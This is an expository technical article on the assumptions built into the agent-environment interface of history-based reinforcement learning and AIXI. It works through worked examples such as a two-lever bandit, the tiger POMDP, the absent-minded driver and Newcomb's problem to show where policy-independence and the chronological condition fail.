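# The formal assumptions of the input-output interface in history-based reinforcement learning and AIXI

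## The agent-environment loop and the assumptions built into it

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error how to act in an unknown world, with a numerical reward as the measure of success. Most of the field uses Markov models, in which the latest observation contains everything from the past that matters for the future. History-based reinforcement learning drops that simplification, so the agent's next action and the world's next response may both depend on everything that has happened since the start. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, a mathematical ideal proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It initially gives every computable world some probability and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to prove what an agent with unlimited computing power could and could not learn.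 Many of the assumptions behind those proofs enter in the description of how agent and world exchange signals, before any learning rule is specified.

### The loop, step by step

The agent and the environment interact in discrete time steps. At step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history before step $t$ is $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) illustrates this with a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, and its observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

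Two rules govern the loop. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each next action for every possible history, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each next percept for every possible history and next action, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. Both rules must cover even histories that never occur, and an environment must specify what would follow an action that the agent never takes.

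*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) describes the agent and environment as two Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on a second shared tape, which the agent reads. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot access. The setup is symmetric except that the agent has a reward to maximize and the environment does not.

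For example, a machine might have two levers, L and R. Each press of L pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, and each press of R pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The machine displays nothing, so the percept is just the payout. This is a multi-armed bandit, which Leike defines as an environment with a single dummy observation and percept probabilities that depend only on the current action. It is one of the simplest environments. Although the history doesn't affect the payout probabilities, a sensible player who doesn't know them will keep count of past payouts.

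### What the product takes for granted

Put a policy and an environment together and they produce a probability for every history. This history distribution, written $\nu^\pi$, is a product over steps:

$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\;\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

(A reader who looks the formula up should know that both Leike and Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, a website with demonstrations of AIXI-like agents, print the left-hand side with an index one step short. A product that runs to $t$ gives the probability of the history through step $t$, percept included.)

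Take a player who picks each lever half the time, and the two-step history "L, 1, R, 0". The player presses L with probability 0.5, L pays with probability 0.7, the player presses R with probability 0.5, and R fails to pay with probability 0.6. The product is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.105. It helps to collect the player's numbers and the machine's numbers separately, and then to change the player:

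| Policy | Player's factors | Machine's factors | Probability of "L, 1, R, 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lever half the time | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.105 |
| L nine times in ten | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.0378 |
| First lever at random, then repeat after a payout and switch after none | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0 |

The machine's column is the same for every policy. The last policy never produces this history, but the payouts 1 and 0 would still have probability 0.42 if someone pressed L and then R.

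That fixed column is the framework's central assumption, and it is easy to miss because the formula looks like an identity. The chain rule of probability splits any single given distribution over alternating actions and percepts into factors of this shape, without assuming anything about the world. The assumption enters when we take the environment's factors from that distribution and multiply them by the factors of a different policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this operation "dual". It maps any policy and any environment to the history distribution of the pair.

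Nearly everything in the theory relies on the freedom to change the policy while keeping the environment fixed. Calling a policy optimal means comparing it with other policies in the same environment, which makes sense only if the environment stays the same when the policy changes. Learning relies on this too. A player who has tried R twenty times at random and now considers pressing it on purpose is assuming that R yields a reward as often when chosen deliberately as when chosen at random.

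The freedom can fail even if the machine is not designed to work against the player. Suppose, as a variation, that player and machine draw on the same random number generator, which produces a fresh number $u$ between 0 and 1 each turn. The machine pays on L if $u$ is below 0.7 and on R if $u$ is below 0.4, as the specification requires. The player presses L if $u$ is below 0.5, and otherwise R. L then always pays and R never does. A second player, who presses L only if $u$ is at least 0.5, finds that L pays with probability 0.4 and R with probability 0.8. Both players press each lever half the time, yet they would draw opposite conclusions about which lever is better, and neither would observe the specified rates of 0.7 for L and 0.4 for R. Hutter's private work tapes rule this out, because anything the agent and environment have in common must pass through the shared tapes and so appear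 in the history.

For the same reason, an environment is not a probability distribution over histories, although the notation $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ makes it look like the conditional part of one. Aslanides warns readers to treat the actions as inputs to the environment, and Leike makes the same point about Hutter's older term, "conditional" semimeasure, which he replaces with "contextual". In the two-lever machine, there are four possible pairs of lever presses. For each pair, the products of the machine's factors sum to 1 over the possible payouts, so they sum to 4 over all sixteen two-step histories. The total becomes 1 only after a policy spreads its own probability over the four pairs.

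### From states to histories

The loop is older than AIXI. Richard Bellman built its main parts in the 1950s for what he called multi-stage decision processes, in which a system has a state, somebody makes a decision, the decision changes the state, and the outcome guides the next decision. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) initially used "policy" for a sequence of decisions, but then argued that nobody needs the entire sequence in advance, because a rule that determines the present decision from the present state is enough. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) applied the idea to a factory machine with several possible sources of failure. The state lists, for each source, the number of items produced since that source was last inspected. Given this list, the rest of the machine's past is irrelevant to whether to inspect it now.

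Hutter kept the decision theory but took the state space to be the space of complete histories (*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, 2003). In 2000, he wrote that the setup for a known environment was nothing remarkable or new, and called it the essence of sequential decision theory. He added a way to act when the environment is unknown. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) became the standard treatment, and Leike's definitions mostly follow it.

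Keeping the complete history makes the framework more general because the agent cannot have left anything out, whereas Bellman's factory manager must know beforehand which numbers belong in the list. Leike gives a further reason for keeping the history. An agent that learns reacts to its whole past, so it is not Markov itself, and a Markov environment therefore cannot contain other learners.

Because the agent's situation is its entire history, no situation ever recurs. On the two-lever machine each step has four possible outcomes (two levers, two payouts), so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories after ten steps, and a player experiences only one of them. Methods that learn from repeated visits to the same state therefore have no repeated visits to use. An agent can learn from a history only if it assumes something about how histories resemble one another, and in this theory that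 assumption comes from its class of candidate environments.

### The assumptions to check

We have now identified seven assumptions, only some of which are visible in the formula. Anyone applying a theorem about such an agent to an actual system has to check whether each assumption holds there.

1. Agent and environment take discrete turns, one action and then one percept.
2. The agent has complete memory, so its policy can use the entire history, unaltered and however long.
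3. The probability of a percept depends only on past actions and percepts, including the action just taken, and never on actions still to come.
4. Given the history and the action, percept probabilities are the same whatever policy the agent follows (policy-independence).
5. The interaction continues: every action brings another percept.
6. Nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy, and percepts affect the agent only as inputs to it.
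7. The true environment belongs to the class of hypotheses to which the agent gives some prior weight (the realizable case).

The division of interaction into discrete turns is probably the least restrictive of these assumptions. Leike points out that a robot's electronics already run at discrete frequencies, though he grants that dividing the robot's operation into steps may seem unnatural because the physical world changes continuously.

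Policy-independence and the ban on overwriting look alike, but they concern different factors of the product. Suppose the two-lever machine has a camera, recognizes a player who follows a fixed plan and lowers the payouts for that player. The machine's factors now change with the policy, so policy-independence fails. Suppose instead that the payouts stay at 0.7 and 0.4, but a magnet clamps the player's hand to R after the first win on R. The machine's factors are unchanged, but the presses no longer come from $\pi$, so the value that a theorem assigns to $\pi$ no longer applies to this player.

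It is harder to notice when the continuation assumption fails. If every press has a one-in-ten chance of burning the machine out, the probabilities of the two payouts after pressing L are 0.63 and 0.27. They sum to 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is not assigned to any percept. Wyeth and Hutter allow for this by using semimeasures, which are probability-like functions in which the probabilities of the possible continuations may sum to less than one. The theory must then specify what value the missing probability has for the agent.

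Hutter's 2003 paper describes AIXI as making no assumptions about the environment except that it is sampled from a computable distribution. This is a fair description of the hypothesis class, and Leike likewise calls realizability a weak assumption when the class includes all computable environments. But it leaves out the other six assumptions on the list, which are built into the interface and which enlarging the hypothesis class does not relax. Even computability excludes some cases of interest. AIXI is itself incomputable, so, as Leike notes, an environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class that the first one considers.

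### Where the loop fits

A chess program comes close to meeting the whole list. Hutter encodes chess as an endless series of games, with one move per step and a reward of 1 only at the end of a game the program wins without an illegal move. The rules require turns, the record of moves is complete, the opponent cannot react to a move before the program makes it, and no position on the board can alter the program's code. Leike calls this picture the dualistic model, because the agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. He considers it accurate for chess, Go and video games, and thinks this explains why it is so widespread in AI research.

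Even in chess, whether policy-independence holds depends on the opponent. An opponent who has a copy of the program can work out before the game which openings it handles badly. The opponent's replies then violate policy-independence, because they depend on what the program would do in positions that have not yet arisen, and not only on the moves it has played.

The agent-environment loop fits less well as the agent becomes more physical. Leike observes that an Atari game always restarts after a loss, while a robot that drives off a cliff may be too damaged to learn from the mistake, so the assumption that the interaction continues is in doubt. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person at a video game who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to suspect that the game is simulating him. A machine that acts in the real world runs on hardware that is part of that world. Events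 there can damage its memory or rewrite its policy, and other agents can inspect its code. In the alternative, which Leike calls the physicalistic model, the environment computes the agent. In 2016 he judged decision making in this model to be underdeveloped. Work on it has continued. For instance, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) models the agent as part of its world. But most published theorems about AIXI and its relatives still assume the dualistic loop.

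## Writing an environment as percept probabilities given actions

Setting up a problem in this framework means specifying $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$, a distribution over percepts for every history and action. There are too many of these distributions to list individually, so people use more compact descriptions of the environment. The two standard ones are the Markov decision process (MDP) and the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and each restricts how the percept probabilities may depend on the history.

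### MDPs and POMDPs as restrictions

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build an MDP from a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of ending up in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. The agent always sees which state it is in. In terms of histories, Leike writes this as

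$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1}a_t)$$

The last observation is the state, and nothing earlier in the history changes the prediction. The percept is the new state together with the reward, and its probability is $T(s,a,s')$ multiplied by the probability of that reward. Because $R$ is only an average, the modeler must also choose a distribution of rewards. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a separate term for this distribution. The description must also specify the starting state, since the first step has no previous observation.

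In a POMDP, the agent no longer sees the state. It sees an observation that depends on the state, and it starts with a probability $b_0(s)$ for each state. Write $p(s',e \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and produces percept $e$. The probability of percepts $e_{1:t}$ when the agent takes actions $a_{1:t}$ is then a sum over everything the hidden states could have been:

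$$\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{s_0,\ldots,s_t} b_0(s_0)\prod_{k=1}^{t} p(s_k,e_k \mid s_{k-1},a_k)$$

Leike writes this definition without the sum and makes percepts depend only on the new state. Kaelbling and colleagues let the observation depend on the action too, which matters whenever some actions serve to gather information. An MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the state.

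### What the double bar means

The expression $\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$ denotes a family of distributions over percept sequences, one for each action sequence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the probability that the environment produces these percepts when the agent takes these actions. Since the actions are only inputs, it is not a joint distribution. It also differs from the ordinary conditional probability of the percepts given the actions.

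The two-lever machine shows the difference. Take the player who picks the first lever at random, repeats it after a payout and switches after none. Suppose we watch many two-step games and keep only those in which the player pressed L and then R:

| Payouts | Probability if someone presses L, then R | Frequency among the switching player's L, R games |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
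| 0, 1 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 0, 0 | 0.18 | 0.6 |

The middle column is $\nu(\cdot \parallel \text{L, R})$, and the last column is the ordinary conditional probability. They differ because this player moves to R only when L has failed to pay, so the second press is perfect evidence about the first payout even though it has no effect on it. For a player who ignores the payouts, the two columns are the same. Anyone who estimates an environment from records of play should therefore not sort the games by their complete action sequences. It's safe to sort by the history up to and including the current action and count what comes next, as long as the policy and environment share no hidden source of randomness.

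Two identities connect the family to the step-by-step probabilities. Fix a sequence of actions and percepts, and write $P_t$ for the double-bar probability of its first $t$ percepts, with $P_0 = 1$. Then

$$P_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}$$

In the machine example, dividing the table's 0.42 by 0.7, the chance that L pays, gives 0.6, the chance that R fails. This division assumes the chronological condition, without which the denominator could depend on $a_t$. The denominator must also be above zero, as *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) specifies. The double-bar form therefore leaves the next prediction undefined after percepts that the environment gives probability zero, while the step-by-step form must specify one. The choice doesn't affect the history distribution, because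 no policy can reach such a history in that environment.

Notation varies considerably between papers. Hutter underlined the percepts to mark them as the uncertain quantities and left the actions plain. Veness and colleagues use a single bar, as do Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*. Their $\rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$ therefore looks like an ordinary conditional probability but has to be read as the middle column above. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) uses the double bar but keeps the older name "conditional semimeasure". Wyeth and Hutter use the double bar for functions that satisfy the chronological condition and contrast them with a joint distribution that generates the entire sequence.

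### Updating a belief about the tiger

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate partial observability with a tiger that waits behind one of two doors, left or right with equal probability. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other door gives +10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

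The agent's belief $b(s)$ is its probability for each hidden state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

Here $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of the observation in the new state. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the sum reduces to the old belief. If the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in "left" and hears the tiger on the left, the numerator is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. The denominator adds the probability that the tiger is on the right but is heard on the left, 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, for a total of 0.5, so the new belief is 0.85. A second signal from the left raises it to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. If the second signal had come from the right, the belief would have returned to 0.5.

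Each denominator in the belief update is the probability of the next percept given the history and the action, so the update also converts a POMDP into the general form, one step at a time. In the tiger example, the probability of hearing the tiger on the left is 0.5 at first, 0.745 after one signal from the left and about 0.829 after two. The first identity then gives 0.5 × 0.745 = 0.3725 for two signals from the left. Summing directly over the hidden position gives the same number, 0.5 × 0.85² + 0.5 × 0.15².

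This is useful for checking a formula copied from elsewhere. Murphy's overview gives the conversion with a hidden-state distribution that depends on past actions but not on past observations. Applied to the tiger example, that formula would give a probability of 0.5 at every step, however often the agent had heard the tiger on the left.

Each belief is computed from the previous belief, the last action and the latest observation, so it is a function of the history and the starting probabilities. It is usually much shorter than the history. Two rounds of listening can produce four different histories but only three beliefs (about 0.97, 0.5 and 0.03), because only the difference between the number of times the agent hears the tiger on each side matters. Kaelbling and colleagues show that once the agent has the correct belief, nothing else about the past would help it. With future rewards discounted,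 the best policy they compute is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the difference must be five.

The tiger's most probable position alone is too crude a summary for choosing an action. It is "left" after both one signal and two, but the expected payoff of opening the right-hand door is −6.5 after one signal, when the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and about +6.7 after two, when the belief is 0.97.

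The update above uses only the observation, but in the general form a percept also contains the reward, which can carry information about the hidden state. Ignoring the reward makes no difference in the tiger problem, because listening always gives a reward of −1 and the reward for opening a door reveals only where the tiger was before the door opened. If the tiger stayed in place afterward, a reward of −100 would reveal its current position, and an agent that updated on observations alone would miss that information.

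### Histories as states

The opposite conversion is always possible, because the histories of any environment $\nu$ can serve as the states. From state $h$, action $a$ leads to the history $hae$ with probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$, and the percept is the last entry of the new state. As Leike notes, this satisfies the definition of a POMDP except that there are infinitely many states. An agent that remembers everything always knows which state it is in, so for that agent the same construction is an MDP.

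Calling an environment a POMDP, or even an MDP, therefore gives no information about it until we know what the states are. The substantive assumption is that the number of states is finite. Using histories as states doesn't meet the conditions of a theorem that requires finitely many states, or requires the agent to return to them, because the agent visits each history at most once.

The construction does make it possible to reuse planning methods. Veness and colleagues took a tree-search algorithm designed for MDPs, which samples possible futures from the current state, and replaced the state with the history. The search then extends the history with each sampled percept, so later predictions within the search take account of what the agent would have learned by then.

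Beliefs can also serve as states. Kaelbling and colleagues define an MDP over beliefs, in which the reward for an action is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. They concede that the agent appears to be rewarded merely for believing it is in a good state, but reply that its beliefs match the true state probabilities because they come from a correct model. This requires knowing $T$ and $O$ in advance, as in the planning problem their paper addresses. An agent in an unknown environment can't compute the correct belief, though it can still keep the history. Murphy calls the exact computation of beliefs and optimal policies wildly intractable, even with a known model.

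### What complete memory secures

All of this assumes an agent that can tell any two histories apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who cannot. He sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

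Without randomness he has only two plans. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. Now suppose that he continues with probability $p$ at each intersection, independently. He gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is largest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin gets him 1.25. A driver with complete memory would get 4 by continuing once and then exiting.

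Randomizing helps the driver only because he draws again at each intersection. If he tossed a coin once in the bar and stuck to the result, he would get an average of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a randomized plan can beat every deterministic one only if the decision maker may face two points on the same path that he cannot tell apart. So someone who forgets an earlier move but still knows which decision he is facing gains nothing from randomizing.

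They also find a conflict between planning and acting. A driver who has planned to continue arrives at an intersection, gives each location probability 1/2, and calculates that exiting would now give an average payoff of 2. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the considerations at the two stages differ but that there is no inconsistency. The dispute does not affect the 4/3, which is the value of the plan calculated at the bar.

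In the history-based framework, the highway is an ordinary environment. The history at the second intersection differs from the history at the first because it already contains the action "continue". The driver is unusual because his policies must assign the same action probabilities after both histories. No choice of $\nu$ can express that restriction, so anyone modeling a forgetful agent has to limit the set of policies explicitly and can no longer rely on a theorem that a deterministic optimal policy exists.

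### Two ways the description goes wrong

The most common mistake is to treat something that isn't Markov as a state. A state is Markov if, once it and the action are fixed, earlier history doesn't change the prediction. In the tiger problem, the last signal alone is not Markov. After the agent hears the tiger on the left, the chance of hearing it there again is 0.829 if the signal before that also came from the left, but only 0.5 if it came from the right. A single video game frame may not be Markov either, because it doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Leike notes that most Atari 2600 games become MDPs once the previous four frames are joined into one percept.

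A faulty state also shows in the agent's performance. Every finite MDP with discounted rewards and no final step has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. If a policy that reacts only to the current state does better when it chooses randomly, the state is missing relevant information, as it is for the driver. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that acts the same way in every corridor that looks the same. They report that such policies tend to get caught in loops, and that random choices help the robot escape. Lecture slides by Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, likewise say that treating observations as states can produce bad policies and that random ones can be better.

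The other mistake is to drop the agent's own last action, which is in the complete history but missing from a summary made of recent observations. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, of which the third is the goal and the others look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall at either end stops the agent. The agent starts on one of the three ordinary squares with equal probability. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs for the four squares are 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves west and makes the same observation, they are 0.9, 0.05, 0 and 0.05. A further move east reaches the goal from the second square if it succeeds and from the fourth if it fails, so the chance of reaching the goal is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.45 after a first move east and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 =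 0.05 after a first move west.

Suppose a modeler records only the observations, not the actions. If the agent picked its first direction with a fair coin, a further move east reaches the goal with probability 0.25 in the records. If it went east nine times in ten, the probability is 0.41. The environment seems to change with the policy, although the four squares are the same. An agent that follows a known deterministic policy and keeps all its percepts could reconstruct the missing actions, so the mistake may stay hidden until the agent starts to explore at random. Murphy avoids it in his diagram of the loop by including the previous action in the observation. When percept probabilities estimated under two policies disagree, it is worth ruling out a missing action before concluding that the world responds to the policy itself.

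## Checking that the environment ignores later actions and the policy itself

After writing down percept probabilities, a modeler still has to check two assumptions behind the product formula. Percepts must not depend on later actions, and they may depend on the agent's policy only through the actions the agent takes.

### Two separate conditions

The chronological condition concerns which actions matter. Take two complete action sequences that begin with the same $t$ actions, $a_{1:t}$, after which one continues with the actions $b$ and the other with the actions $c$. The first $t$ percepts must have the same probabilities under both:

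$$\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}\,b) = \nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}\,c) \quad\text{for all continuations } b \text{ and } c$$

Hutter's definition of an environment requires that percepts up to time $t$ not depend on later actions. This lets us write only $a_{1:t}$ after the double bar.

Policy-independence concerns whether anything besides the actions matters. Write $\nu_\pi$ for the percept probabilities when the agent follows policy $\pi$. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any action sequence, the condition is

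$$\nu_\pi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:\infty}) = \nu_{\pi'}(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:\infty})$$

When both conditions hold, the subscript and the later actions drop out, which leaves the single function $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. The two-lever machine with a camera violates policy-independence because it lowers the payouts for a player who follows a fixed plan, but for any one player its payouts never depend on later presses. Now suppose players mail in a list of ten presses, and the first percept is the number of L's on the list. The machine responds the same way to identical lists, however the players chose them, so policy-independence holds. The chronological condition fails because the first percept depends on nine later presses.

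Dependence on later actions is easy to confuse with dependence on the policy. Someone who records only the first press and the first percept will find that the percept's frequencies differ between players who favor L and players who favor R. They may conclude that the machine responds to the policy, but the difference disappears when they also record the later presses and compare runs with the same presses.

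### Three tests

The way a percept is recorded can make it depend on a later action. Suppose a heating controller acts every hour on the hour, and its log stores the average temperature from half an hour before each action to half an hour after. The noon reading then includes the effect of the noon action, although it is logged as information the controller had before acting. Averaging over the preceding hour instead fixes this. A good way to check for such a dependence is to choose some actions by coin toss and see whether the earlier readings differ between heads and tails. A correlation between readings and later actions chosen by the controller is not enough to show a violation, since a controller that turns the heat on when it is cold will also produce one.

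To check whether a percept depends on the policy's action probabilities as well as the action drawn, one can compare the percept's probabilities under two policies with different action probabilities, after the same history and action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of days, and careful driving looks worthwhile. If the company then deploys cars that are always careful, other drivers learn this and cut them off, so a careful day goes worse than it did when the car chose at random.

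*Does a percept depend on what the policy would do in histories that never occur?* *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that rewards an agent for ignoring rewards. The first percept has reward 0. After each action, the environment simulates the agent on the same history with every reward replaced by 0. It gives a reward of 1 if the simulated agent takes the same action as the real one, and −1 otherwise.

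One player in this environment always presses A. Another starts with A, then presses B whenever the latest reward is exactly 0 and A otherwise. Both receive 1 for their first press, because the zeroed history is identical to the real one. Both then press A again. The constant player receives another 1, but the other receives −1, because its simulated copy is given a reward of 0 and presses B. Their histories and actions were the same until these rewards. After the start, real rewards are always 1 or −1, so the second player never presses B, and nobody could tell the two policies apart by watching their presses. To check whether the environment ignores the policy itself, a modeler has to find out how the environment works, and in particular whether anything in it has access to the agent's code or a copy of the agent.

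### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing \$1,000. A predictor with 99% accuracy has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both.

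With a deterministic policy, this fits the formalism without difficulty. The action is to take one box or both, and the percept is the payoff:

| Action | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | \$1,000,000 with probability 0.99 | \$0 with probability 0.01 | \$990,000 |
| Both boxes | \$1,001,000 with probability 0.01 | \$1,000 with probability 0.99 | \$11,000 |

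The predictor can move first without violating the chronological condition, because the condition restricts only percepts and the player sees the contents only after acting. Bell and colleagues likewise note that a predictor with fixed accuracy makes the problem an ordinary MDP, as long as the player can't randomize unpredictably. A player who chose by tossing an unpredictable coin would reduce the accuracy to 50%, and the table would no longer apply.

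A second model fits the formalism equally well. Suppose the opaque box is full with a fixed probability $q$, whatever the player does. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $1{,}000{,}000q$, and two-boxing always adds 1,000. If $q = 0.99$, this model gives a habitual one-boxer exactly the payoff probabilities in the table, but it predicts \$991,000 for two-boxing where the table has \$11,000. Both models satisfy both conditions, so the formalism can't settle which is right. (Evidential decision theory evaluates the choice with the first model, and causal decision theory with the second.)

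In a further variant, the second box is transparent too. To fit the order of turns, we treat entering the room as the player's first action. The first percept is the sight of a full or empty box, and the second action is the choice. If we keep the 99% figure, the second box is full with probability 0.99 when the player goes on to take one box and 0.01 when the player goes on to take both. The first percept now depends on a later action, so the values given by the product formula need not sum to 1. For a player who takes one box if the second is full and both if it is empty, the two possible histories get 0.99 each, for a total of 1.98. For a player who does the reverse, the total is 0.02, and no predictor can be 99% accurate because this player always does the opposite of what the box's contents imply.

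The problem becomes well defined if the predictor forecasts only what the policy would do on seeing a full box. It fills the box with probability 0.99 if the policy would then take one box, and with probability 0.01 if it would take both. The history probabilities now sum to 1 for every policy, and the chronological condition holds for each fixed policy. But policy-independence fails, because even when the player finds the box empty, the probability of that outcome depends on what the policy would have done if the box had been full.

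### What a learner does when the box follows the policy

In the opaque box example, suppose the predictor knows the player's probability $p$ of one-boxing and fills the box with that same probability, but does not know which action the player will draw. One-boxing is then worth $1{,}000{,}000p$, two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$, and the policy as a whole is worth $1{,}000 + 999{,}000p$.

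| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 | 900,100 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 100,900 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In every row, two-boxing is worth 1,000 more than one-boxing. A learner that compares the two actions at its current $p$ will therefore two-box more often. This moves it down the table, where the difference is still 1,000.

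Bell and colleagues study this kind of problem in general. Their Newcomblike decision process is an MDP whose transitions $T(s,a,\pi)$ and rewards $R(s,a,s',\pi)$ also depend on the policy. They consider learners that estimate each action's future reward in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Let $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ be the true expected value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while otherwise following $\pi$. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in every state $s$, each action it takes with positive probability maximizes $q_\pi(a \mid s)$.

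The main theorem concerns learners that become greedy in the limit and whose estimates become accurate if the policy converges. If such a learner's policy converges, the limit must be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. Q-learning and two related methods meet the accuracy condition if they explore forever with suitable learning rates and the environment depends continuously on the policy. In the table above, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box, so such a learner can't converge to one-boxing, even though one-boxing pays a thousand times as much. The theorem applies only to the limit. While the policy is still changing, estimates may be inaccurate because they average payoffs from periods when $p$ was different.

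Without endless exploration, the learner's limit need only satisfy the weaker condition that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy satisfies this trivially, so a learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough may keep one-boxing forever. It then ends up with far more money than if it had learned that two-boxing adds 1,000.

Policy-dependence can also mean that only a randomized policy is optimal. In Death in Damascus, a problem from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a traveler chooses between two cities, and Death has gone to the one where he expects to find the traveler. Bell and colleagues let Death choose each city with the same probability as the traveler and give survival a reward of 10. If the traveler stays in Damascus with probability $p$, the expected reward is $20p(1-p)$. This is 0 for both deterministic policies and has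 a maximum of 5 at $p = 1/2$. So when a randomized policy does better than every deterministic one, the cause may be a faulty state, but it may also be policy-dependence. The standard method of backward induction also fails in these problems.

Here the best policy is strongly ratifiable, but some learners still can't reach it. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value except for a small, shrinking share of random exploration, so it never mixes evenly and can't converge in Death in Damascus. A softmax learner gives higher probability to actions with higher estimates, and a "temperature" controls how strongly it favors them. Bell and colleagues ran softmax learners on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which gives an expected reward of about 6.7, compared with 5 for always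 going there. Over at least 20,000 runs per cooling schedule, the learners reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough, but often failed when it fell faster.

Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem and prove that softmax learners almost surely never converge on it. They conjecture the same for a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent copies the learner's action probabilities, a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. Always playing rock gives a draw every round, worth 0, while an even mixture of the three actions averages −3. But paper beats an opponent who always plays rock, so the learner switches to paper, and the opponent's probabilities change with it. In five runs of an ε-greedy learner, the preferred action kept changing, at longer and longer intervals.

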